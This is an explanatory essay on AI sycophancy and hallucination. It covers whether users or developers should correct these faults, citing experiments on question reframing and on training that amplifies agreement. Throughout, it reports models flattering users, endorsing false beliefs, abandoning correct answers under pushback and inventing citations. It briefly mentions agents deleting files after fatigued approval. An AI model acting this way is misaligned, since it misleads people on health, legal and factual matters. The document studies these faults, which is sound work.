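# Relying on Users to Correct AI Misbehaviour: Evidence and Limits

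## What users are asked to do, and which faults it is meant to offset

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude sometimes give false answers, or answers that lean towards what the user already seems to believe. The companies that build them work on both faults, but also ask users to compensate by phrasing questions neutrally, checking answers elsewhere, asking for counterarguments and, when an assistant can act on a computer, approving its actions. Some governments and universities give similar advice. These measures are user-side safeguards, meaning that they protect people only if they do something. A developer-side safeguard is built into the model or the product and works even for users who have never heard of it.

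If a user types "I think my colleague is in the wrong" into a chatbot, it will likely agree. If the same user asks "Is my colleague in the wrong?", it is more likely to weigh both sides. This example comes from TechRadar's *Chatbots respond not just to what you ask, but how you ask*, an article on research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the institute (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), also uses matched statements and questions on health, where the consequences can be more serious than in a quarrel at work. One is the claim that stopping a prescribed medicine is mainly a matter of personal autonomy and only secondarily a medical decision. A user who states that as a settled view and gets agreement may act on it.

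### Sycophancy and hallucination

The fault in these examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Dubois and colleagues score it on five facets: excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement, tailoring the answer to what the user seems to want, and language that seeks approval. Their test questions have no single correct answer, so a sycophantic reply in their study is one-sided but not necessarily false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the model endorses a false belief. The difference matters when judging advice to users, because a user can look up a false claim but not whether a colleague is in the wrong.

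Sycophancy also appears after the model has answered. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes asking an AI tool for feedback on a poem. The tool praised the poem, then agreed it was trash when Illingworth said so. Models can also give in on factual questions. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covers a November 2026 study in which UNESCO and University College London pushed back on correct answers about climate science. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. As Illingworth points out, the study names only two of the 15 and gives no results by model, so readers cannot tell how the assistant they use behaved. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and one of the three gave way.

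Hallucination is plausible model output that is false or has no source. Examples in OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* include wrong dates, fabricated quotes and references to studies that do not exist. Hallucination can be unrelated to the user's opinions. Even a neutral question can produce an invented citation, which the user can detect only with outside knowledge or an outside source.

A well-studied possible cause of sycophancy is the way developers train assistants. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text. People then compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts those choices by scoring each reply. Further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring replies while limiting how far it drifts from the base model. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, agreement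 earns a higher score. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this training, in which the developer multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a base model endorses a user's false belief in 40% of its replies, every agreeing reply scores one point above every correcting one, and $\beta$ is 1, training raises the share to 64%. If the base model almost never endorsed the falsehood, the change is close to zero, because there is little to amplify.

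OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2025, after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made answers overly supportive. It said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In its account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company also describes reward signals from a variety of sources, so human ratings are one signal among several.

Ratings cannot fully explain sycophancy either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models through the later stages known as post-training. Every base model already shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. When the user objected without naming an alternative answer, base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained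 version dropped them more often than its base did. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and large commercial assistants may differ. If the pattern does carry over, then when a user tests an answer by arguing with it and the assistant backs down, that is very weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

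### The advice and who gives it

Some of the advice is to turn a stated opinion into a neutral question before the model answers it, a technique called question reframing. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its research for general readers, recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of saying "I believe X is true". The recommendation is based on an experiment in which questions drew far less sycophantic replies than statements of the same claim. The government publicised the finding in April 2026, according to MLex's *Phrasing of prompts can shift chatbots' agreement levels, UK testing finds* (2026). Users can also have the chatbot do the rephrasing, using a prompt from TechRadar: "Rewrite my input as a question, then answer that question."

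Anthropic's explainer *What is sycophancy in AI models?*, on its *AI Fluency* page, recommends neutral wording, asking for counterarguments, cross-checking against trustworthy sources and starting a fresh conversation. Starting afresh removes the earlier conversation, which an assistant takes into account when it replies. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that, over a long exchange, this context can cause a model to begin mirroring the user's viewpoints, which may make it less accurate. Universities teach similar lessons. BYU-Idaho's *Key AI Terms*, for example, likens a sycophantic model to a "yes-man" and lists practices to counter sycophancy.

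Most advice about hallucination tells users to check the model's output. In its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic writes that users "should not rely on Claude as a singular source of truth". It asks them to scrutinise high-stakes advice and, when Claude has searched the web, to review the pages it cites, which may contain context missing from its summary. OpenAI writes, "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source", and asks users always to verify quotes, data, technical information and references to outside documents. Anthropic's five-minute tutorial *Why do AI models hallucinate?* offers tactics for spotting errors during a conversation.

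Chat products also carry a general disclaimer, the best known being "ChatGPT can make mistakes." It appears where people use the product, whereas help pages reach mainly those who look for them. But the disclaimer is the same whether the answer is a recipe or a drug dose, while help pages identify the kinds of content that most need checking.

Anthropic's *Can you trust what AI tells you?* leaves users to decide how much to trust an assistant and how much to check. It compares the assistant to a doctor, whose patient would not question a recommendation to eat more carrots but would probably want a second opinion before surgery. This approach is sensible, but it depends on users knowing in advance which answers could do serious harm if wrong. A question about a tax deadline or a computer setting can seem minor until a wrong answer causes trouble.

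The two kinds of advice also differ in what they require of users. Reframing takes a few words and no expertise, but users have to notice each time they state an opinion. Checking takes time and sometimes requires the knowledge the user came to the assistant to get. *General AI security for everyday users*, from the Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre, advises people to treat AI-generated code and system commands as untrusted unless a knowledgeable person reviews them. This is sound security practice, but many everyday users will not have such a person available.

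### Supplement, stopgap or substitute

The same sentence of advice can do quite different jobs, depending on what the developer does besides giving it.

User correction can supplement developer-side safeguards. Anthropic publishes an explainer on sycophancy for users and also trains its models against it. In a study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, Anthropic reports that new training data halved sycophancy in relationship guidance between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users of the newer model get that improvement without reading the explainer. The UK AI Security Institute also addresses both users and developers. It suggests that developers add an instruction to rephrase the input as a question to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Users can apply the same technique by hand, but they don't have to remember to do so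 if the developer has added the instruction.

Advice can also be a stopgap that users rely on until developers fix the model. TechRadar presents question reframing this way, and adds that the burden should not fall entirely on people. But a stopgap may last a long time. New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reports on an interview with Turley, an OpenAI executive, from the period of GPT-5, a 2025 model that gave incorrect responses about 10% of the time. Turley recommended using ChatGPT as a second opinion and did not expect the company to solve the problem soon. Models have improved a good deal since then, but OpenAI still asks users to verify important information.

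Finally, advice can be a substitute for a fix, when the developer could reduce a fault but tells users to deal with it instead. A user of OpenAI's community forum objected to this in *ChatGPT confidently provides unverified procedural information*, a post about confident but wrong instructions for things like phone settings, spreadsheets and road routes. The user argued that telling people to ask ChatGPT to verify its answer "places the burden on the user to recognise when ChatGPT might be hallucinating". The argument holds because the people who most need an answer are often the least able to check it. Someone who doesn't already know the software, for example, may accept a wrong instruction. One forum post is not evidence of how often this happens, or of what OpenAI intends.

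These uses differ in what happens to a user who ignores the advice. If the advice is a supplement, that user still has whatever protection the developer has built. If it is a stopgap, the user is exposed for now, and the developer still has to fix the fault. Only a substitute shifts the burden fully to the user, whose own effort is then the only protection. The wording of the advice rarely shows which of these it is. A developer could write "Check important information" whether it has worked hard to correct the model or left it alone.

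### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Several steps lie between advising users to check an answer and protecting them from an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates these steps in a review of research on how people handle AI errors. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision, and it becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong.

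Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice to give before moving out, and it answers one month when the lease requires two. The tenant may doubt the answer, fail to find the lease, and give one month's notice anyway, which is skepticism followed by reliance without verification. Or the tenant may try to verify the answer on a housing website but fail, because the page they find is about a different kind of tenancy that also requires one month, and become more confident than before. Or the tenant may distrust the answer, check nothing, and give three months' notice to be safe, which avoids relying on the error without discovering it.

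A disclaimer acts mainly at the start of this sequence. It can make people aware that any answer might need checking, but as Blanchard and colleagues observe, it does not specify which ones do. A company may also undercut this warning by marketing its assistant as reliable, which invites customers to treat the output as already checked. Links to sources act later, by making answers easier to verify. Question reframing is not part of the sequence, because it changes the reply before the user has anything to doubt.

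Researchers have measured these steps unevenly. Of the eighteen studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, two examine skepticism and six examine verification, while reliance appears throughout. This makes it hard to tell why people keep relying on wrong answers after a warning. They may never have doubted the answers, may have doubted them without checking, or may have checked badly. A more prominent warning might help people who never had a doubt, but it would not help someone who checked badly, like the tenant reading the wrong page.

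## The arguments for and against leaving correction to users

### The case for user responsibility

The best reason to leave some correction to users is that they know things about their own situation that a developer cannot know. A remark about stopping a prescribed medicine may come from a patient, a novelist or a pharmacy student, and an agreeable reply is dangerous only to the patient. If a developer made its assistant treat every such remark as a medical emergency, it would spoil the product for the novelist and the student. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar point about regulation, arguing that rules aimed at chips or models are blunt, while users and the businesses that deploy a model know more about how people use it.

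But the patient may understand what depends on an answer without knowing which sentence in it is false. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) draws on research that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, meaning something whose quality the buyer cannot observe directly. Buyers then rely on surface cues such as fluent language and a confident tone, which a language model can produce whether or not it is right. Some faults also have nothing to do with the user's situation, such as inventing a court case when the user asked for a real one.

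Users will also have to check some answers whatever developers do, since no model is free of error. But this only justifies checking for the errors that remain after developers have done their part, and it does not establish how many should remain. Users make mistakes too, which is an equally good argument against depending on them.

Leaving correction to users also allows for differences in taste. One writer wants encouragement to finish a draft and another wants every weak line marked, so a single manner would disappoint many people. But a developer can let users choose the manner and still train the model to correct false claims whichever they choose. Manner is harder to separate from substance when there is no fact to correct. If someone asks whether to forgive a sister, a warm answer and a blunt one may recommend different things, and the user has a fair claim to choose between them.

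The remaining worry is that legal liability for errors would make developers too restrictive. A newspaper can review every sentence before it prints, as the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* points out, but a developer cannot review every output. To avoid lawsuits, it would need broad restrictions and might block whole subjects. Someone asking about drug doses would then get a refusal when a careful answer would have helped.

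The usual reply is that liability need not require perfection. According to Lawfare, products liability law in the United States aims, at least in theory, to encourage precautions that prevent enough damage to justify their cost. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would adapt negligence law, which holds developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and add a doctrine for models that malfunction. These replies weaken the worry but don't remove it, because a developer that pays damages for harmful answers but nothing for withholding helpful ones may still refuse too much. However, the worry is about heavy liability, and a developer can take responsibility for reducing a fault without agreeing to pay for every instance of it.

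### Advice as a chain

Advice protects users only if it reaches them, they apply it, and it works. The share of misleading answers it stops is the proportion of users it reaches, times the proportion of those users who apply it, times the proportion of cases in which it works when applied.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers mislead. Advice reaches 60% of users, 30% of those apply it, and it works 70% of the time. The share of answers that still mislead is

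$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.60 \times 0.30 \times 0.70) = 0.0874,$$

or 8.74%. A developer fix that halves the rate leaves 5%, and nobody has to do anything.

Improving only one link does not close the gap. If the advice reached everyone, 7.9% of answers would still mislead users. If it always worked, 8.2% would, and if everyone it reached applied it, 5.8% would. Advice can still add to the fix. If it is just as effective against the errors that remain after the fix, the two together would leave 4.37% of answers misleading.

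Under other assumptions, correction by users works better than the developer's fix. In a law firm that requires its staff to check citations, the advice might reach 95% of them, 90% of those might comply, and the check might work 80% of the time. Only 3.16% of answers would then mislead users. The firm would get this result by training and supervising its staff, which a developer cannot do for the public.

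An average can also hide which users are protected. In the next example, also invented, everyone asks the same number of questions. Most users rarely get misleading answers and follow advice fairly well, but a minority often get misleading answers and hardly follow advice at all.

| Users | Share of users | Misleading answers before advice | Share of these that advice stops | Misleading answers after advice |
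|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 80% | 5% | 15% | 4.25% |
| Higher risk | 20% | 30% | 3% | 29.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 12.6% (average over users) | 9.22% |

As in the first example, average protection is 12.6% and the starting rate is 10%. But 60% of the misleading answers go to the fifth of users with the least protection, so the advice stops only 7.8% of all misleading answers. The reduction equals the average error rate times the average protection, plus the covariance between users' error rates and their protection. Here the covariance is negative, which cuts the reduction from 1.26 percentage points to 0.78. A developer fix that halved the rate for everyone would lower the rate for the least protected fifth from 30% to 15%.

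Users who receive sycophantic answers are plausibly less likely to check them. People who are sure of a false belief tend to state it as fact, which invites agreement, and they see little reason to rephrase it or look it up. A survey that counts how many people check answers would miss this pattern unless it also measured who receives the sycophantic ones.

### When ignoring advice is reasonable

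In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) gave an explanation other than laziness for why people ignore computer security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If the advice lowers the chance of harm by $\Delta p$ and the harm causes a loss of $H$, following it is worthwhile only when the effort is worth less than $\Delta p \times H$.

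Herley applied this to the advice that users should read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. By the paper's estimates, phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours clearing up, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so users had even less to gain. Herley also found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty security certificates had ever saved a user from harm.

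The calculation is different for AI assistants because wrong answers are far more common than successful phishing. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 70% of errors, and 10% of answers are wrong. Checking is worthwhile on average if a wrong answer would lose the user more than about 43 minutes (three minutes divided by 0.07). On these invented figures, it makes sense to trust a recipe but check the notice period on a lease. If the developer halves the error rate, the threshold doubles to 86 minutes, and users can sensibly check less. Question reframing takes seconds, so it passes Herley's test much more easily.

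Herley also assumed that users had a fair idea of the risk, and a better one than the experts who warned them about worst cases. That is reasonable for stolen money, which people usually notice, but much less so for a false belief that an assistant has confirmed, because the user may never discover the error and no bank will refund the loss. Ignoring the advice can therefore be rational for most everyday questions and a serious mistake for a few. Herley thought much advice was beneficial but wanted the people who give it to set priorities and retire what no longer helps, whereas "Check important information" leaves users to decide which information is important.

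### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

If users are often right to save their effort, someone else may be able to prevent the harm more easily. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's theory of accident law assigns responsibility to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and then to act on the comparison. A warning costs almost nothing to print, but a reader who cannot find the error is not a cheap avoider, because they cannot act on the warning.

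*Mapping AI Policy* applies the test to a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added guardrails, a platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest. The paper still suggests starting with developers and deployers for hallucinations, and with users for deliberate misuse.

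When a fault affects many people in the same way, the work of fixing it should be compared with the work of all the user checks the fix would replace. A single three-minute check takes far less work than retraining a model, but a million such checks take 50,000 hours. Users must also repeat them with every new batch of answers, while the developer makes the fix once.

According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts could work out who could have avoided a harm more cheaply, because technology keeps changing and courts lack the necessary information. He favoured strict liability, which does not require courts to judge how reasonably the defendant behaved. His objection has some force for AI, where a fix that was impractical last year may be routine now. But it concerns precise calculations in court, and a developer deciding what to work on can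 use rough estimates.

Sometimes both parties need to act, and an arrangement that motivates one can discourage the other. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, who must choose between a safe action and a risky one that could harm a third party. An AI system gives a recommendation. With probability $p$ the system is reliable and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise the recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability $(1+p)/2$. The professional can pay to check for a hallucination, and the check sometimes finds one.

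When the professional is liable, they have the right incentives to check the AI's output. They ignore a very inaccurate system, act on a very accurate one without checking, and check a system of intermediate accuracy if checking is effective enough to justify the effort. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers cannot observe the investment and will not pay extra for it. Developer liability restores the reason to invest but distorts the professional's choices. Some professionals check too little because someone else will pay for the harm. Others avoid the AI altogether because they expect that they would not bother to check and fear for their reputation.

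De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable is better only when getting the user to check is critical, and that the balance can shift towards developer liability as the technology improves. They also find that when users become better at checking, the developer may settle for a less accurate system. Training users better could therefore backfire if it reduces the pressure on developers to improve accuracy.

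Their model concerns harm to third parties, whereas people who act on a chatbot's bad advice often suffer the loss themselves. For the developer, this is much like user liability, because someone else bears the loss. Real buyers do know more than those in the model, because journalists and researchers publish accuracy tests. Competition should also give developers some reason to improve.

### Hazard controls and misplaced blame

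Workplace safety experts have long ranked protections by how much they rely on people to act. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US government's institute for occupational safety research, puts eliminating a hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and, last, personal protective equipment. NIOSH explains that the top three are more effective because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". An archived version of the *Hierarchy of Controls* page adds that eliminating a hazard may be cheap while a process is being designed but difficult once it is running.

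International product safety guidance puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies this order to protections for advanced AI. For sycophancy, the order would put better training first, a system prompt that reframes questions second, and a help page last. The help page still has to suit its readers. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study of a draft of the EU law, quotes a requirement that providers consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect users to have.

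The analogy is imperfect because a factory can stop using a toxic solvent, but no developer can remove every false answer. The ranking also describes only what generally works, so a poor system prompt could do less good than a well-enforced check. But the ranking may place advice to users too high, since an employer can require workers to wear goggles and see whether they do, while a developer has no such control over people at home.

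The ranking also doesn't mean that developers should drop the lower levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws but can protect much better when layered. Layers help most when they fail on different occasions, but a false answer plausible enough to get past the developer's tests may well get past the user too.

People who are relied on to catch a system's failures may also be blamed for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares these people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that they absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation instead of a driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading.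 Early news coverage still focused on human error.

Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had looked down just before the impact and faced possible criminal charges. Elish does not deny that operators make mistakes, but criticises designers for relying on them to take over suddenly from a machine that usually works, which people are bad at doing.

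Operators are not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses after a software fault, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technician could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months studying the causes by the time the public heard of it. Elish's cases show that operators can be wrongly blamed, but not how often this happens.

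Asking a chatbot a question is also less like running a reactor, since the user can usually stop and think before acting. The comparison fits better when an AI agent asks a user to approve its actions one after another. After many harmless requests, users pay less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They may then approve a harmful action, such as deleting files, without noticing, and the log will still show that they approved it.

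### Why user choice may not correct sycophancy

A more hopeful view is that users can fix the fault together, by giving poor ratings to assistants that flatter them. Whether this works depends on what those ratings reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in their idealised version of training, the share of replies that endorse a user's false belief changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

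Here $p$ is the share of such replies in the base model. The average of the multiplier $e^{\beta r}$ is $m_1$ for agreeing replies, $m_0$ for correcting ones and $Z$ for all replies. Whether the share rises or falls therefore depends only on which kind of reply has the larger average multiplier. In the earlier example, the formula gives the same rise from 40% to 64%.

Training can favour correction even when the people who compare replies prefer agreement most of the time. If training changes the model only slightly and the reward model can match people's choices exactly, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative,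 so training would favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view or objection. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

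Feedback can therefore reduce sycophancy, but only if people reward replies that correct them, and many prefer the agreeable answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake in it. They did not test this, but people who use a chatbot's thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own prompts. A careful user who rephrases a question gets a better answer, but this does not change what the model learns from other people's ratings.

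People could also switch to a less sycophantic assistant, a possibility the theory does not cover, but they would first have to notice the fault. The developer can act more directly by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the 40% example, a one-point penalty cancels the advantage and returns the share to 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of correction prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and it does not remove any sycophancy already in the base model.

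### Deciding who should do what

Responsibility for correcting a fault should depend first on who can detect it before it does harm. Someone who cannot tell that an answer is wrong should not be the only safeguard against it, however easy a check would be. Where several parties could detect the fault, the one who can fix it with the least time and expense should do so, counting the time of every user who would otherwise have to check.

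If people return more often to an assistant that agrees with them, the developer gains from sycophancy and has less reason to remove it, so outsiders should want evidence that the developer has tried. The more severe and less reversible a harm is, the stronger the case for preventing it. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that when the law acts only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow and expensive.

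By these criteria, developers can leave the tone of feedback on a poem to the user, who can see it and change it with a sentence. To catch invented or misused references, a developer can have software check whether each cited work exists, and a reader with access to the work can judge whether it supports the claim. The developer is mainly responsible for preventing an AI from agreeing with a patient who has decided to stop a medicine, because the patient is already convinced and the harm may be permanent. When an agent deletes files, the user knows which ones matter, but the developer can make deletions reversible and have the agent ask for approval only before the few actions that nobody can undo.

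## Tests on models: does rephrasing a request reduce agreement?

The last link in the chain is whether the advice works when applied. Researchers can test this without recruiting users by sending a model the same request in several wordings and comparing the replies. Such tests support asking neutral questions quite well, but they provide much less support for arguing with an assistant to see whether it holds firm.

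### The AI Security Institute's experiment

Dubois and colleagues used 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people might disagree, covering hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. GPT-5 wrote each question and ten matching assertions. Five affirmed the claim, one as a plain statement and the others beginning "I believe", "I am convinced", "the user believes" and "the user is convinced". Each of the five had a counterpart that denied the claim. This gave 11 wordings per question and 440 prompts in total.

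The team sent every prompt ten times to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the replies, giving 0 to 3 points for each of the five facets of sycophancy, so a reply could score from 0 to 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and the paper reports that replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. That figure is hard to interpret because 24% of the 15-point scale would be 3.6 points, yet the median score was only 1 and ten of every eleven prompts were assertions. Assertions clearly drew more sycophancy than questions, but the typical reply was only slightly sycophantic.

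The finer comparisons use an ordered logistic regression, a statistical model that separates the effect of wording from the effects of topic, model, grader and length. It gives each condition a coefficient, where zero is the average of the conditions in that analysis and a lower number means less sycophancy. If one condition's coefficient is $d$ higher than another's in the same analysis, the odds that a reply scores above any given level are $e^d$ times as high.

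Plain statements had a coefficient of −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. Nearly all of the increase comes between the statement and the belief, where the odds of a higher score more than double. Going from "I believe" to "I am convinced" raises them by only about 10%. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a steady rise with the user's certainty, but "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" is not obviously more certain than the bare claim. The models may be responding more to the mention of a person who holds the view than to how firmly that person holds it. First-person wording (0.88) drew somewhat more sycophancy than third-person wording (0.66).

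### Which rewording worked best

The team then tried to remove the effect with instructions in the system prompt. In two-step reframing, one model turned the user's assertion into a question and passed it to a second model to answer. In one-step reframing, a single model restated the assertion as a question and answered it in the same reply. The team also tried telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" and, in a separate test, to change "I" to "the user" before answering. Control prompts left out the rewording.

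The third-person test covered only first-person assertions and had its own control, so its coefficients are not directly comparable with the others. The last column of the table converts each gap into odds.

| Instruction | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| **All assertions** | | |
| Control | 1.13 | 1 |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
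| One-step question reframing | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step question reframing | −0.55 | 0.19 |
| **First-person assertions only** | | |
| Control | 1.42 | 1 |
| Third-person rewording | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Two-step reframing clearly reduced agreement the most, followed by one-step reframing and then the plain instruction. Third-person rewording reduced agreement less than the plain instruction did on the same assertions, so a user gains little by presenting their opinion as someone else's.

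One-step question reframing worked less well than the two-step version. A likely reason is that the original opinion stays in the prompt. Users who type a neutral question from the start give the assistant roughly what the second model received in the two-step test, while those who state an opinion and add TechRadar's request to rewrite it as a question are using the one-step version.

No human users took part, however. Models wrote the prompts, rewrote them and graded the replies, and each exchange lasted a single turn. A person rewriting their own opinion may leave traces of it that a model following a template would remove. The two graders' sycophancy scores also differed by 1.44 on the coefficient scale, more than the 0.97 effect of one-step reframing. Both graded every reply, so their disagreement does not explain the ranking, but it is a good reason to put little weight on the absolute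 scores.

The experiment also did not measure accuracy, and Dubois and colleagues list reframing's effect on accuracy as a question for future work. GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than the two newer models, so current assistants may have less sycophancy for reframing to remove.

These tests usually reach models through a programming interface, not the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and found large differences between the interface and the app in how the models behaved. Rephrasing a request may therefore reduce agreement more or less in the app than it does in tests.

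The team tested a system prompt, so the results bear most directly on rewriting by the developer. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, and suggest exceptions for people who want reassurance.

The results also partly support the worry that advice to ask neutrally misses the people who most need it, since wording that expressed conviction drew the most sycophancy. It is plausible that convinced people are also the least likely to ask neutrally, but the experiment did not test this because it involved no users.

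### What a neutral question has to leave out

Phrasing a request as a question is not enough to prevent added agreement if the user states a choice first. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, some released as late as October 2026, on 20 personal decisions, such as which of two job offers to take. Every prompt required a yes or a no, and Parikh tried both options in each decision so that a model's own preference between them would cancel out. When the user announced a choice ("I've settled on" one option) before asking whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models, although the wording of the question had not changed.

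Even among questions that reveal no preference, wording affects how often models say yes. When asked "Should I go with" one option, the models said yes 71% of the time on average. They said yes 48% of the time when asked whether it was "the better choice", and 31% of the time when the prompt named both options. An adviser who always preferred one of the two would average 50%, so models must often be saying yes to both options in the first case and to neither in the last. Someone who follows the advice to ask a question, such as "Should I take the startup job?", may still get a yes whichever option they ask about.

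Parikh's results also complicate the idea that sounding certain invites agreement. Ending a claim with "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than ending it with "right?", and the direction was the same in 103 models. Many newer models agreed less often with "right?" than with a neutral question. The same models still went along with "I've settled on", so they were not resisting leading questions in general. Parikh suggests that they respond to the form of the request. If developers trained them against phrases like "right?", a test that used those phrases could make the problem look solved when it wasn't.

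These were mostly low-stakes choices with no correct answer, and the method cannot distinguish a "no" from a refusal. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 openly available models on about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. Each question came alone, with a correct opinion, or with an incorrect one. After stating an opinion, the user still asked for the answer. Every model did worst when the opinion was wrong.

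Accuracy fell most when the wording presented the mistake as shared. "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Here confidence did have the expected effect, and an opinion the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. Saying the answer was for a very important project made little difference compared with saying the user was just curious, so stressing the stakes probably won't get users a much more careful answer.

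A user who withholds a correct opinion may get a worse answer, because correct opinions made every model more accurate. But users rarely know in advance which of their opinions are correct. If the assistant reaches the user's view unprompted, that is some evidence for the view, and much stronger evidence than agreement after hearing it. The sensible compromise is to state the facts and leave out the conclusion. For example, a patient can list symptoms and medicines without adding that the medicine is to blame.

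### Asking for counterarguments

Anthropic's advice to ask for counterarguments has less direct support. The closest experiment, *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), tested six models on contested yes-or-no questions, with added remarks that leaned one way or the other. *SWAY* divides how often a model takes a position when the user leans towards it by how often it takes the same position when the user leans away, and the score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. A score of 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model takes the position ten times as often when the user favours it.

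Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy in some, had little effect on others and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The instruction had the least effect when the user sounded most certain. In the AI Security Institute's experiment, a similar instruction reduced sycophancy on average, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

A longer prompt did much better. It contained ten worked examples of identifying what the user was suggesting, considering what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, reasoning from general knowledge and only then deciding. Claude Opus 4.6's score with a very certain user fell from 1.40 to 0.02, which means the ratio fell from about 25 to about 1. Most of the other models' scores also came close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against very certain users, leaned further against them, so the method can overcorrect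 into undue disagreement.

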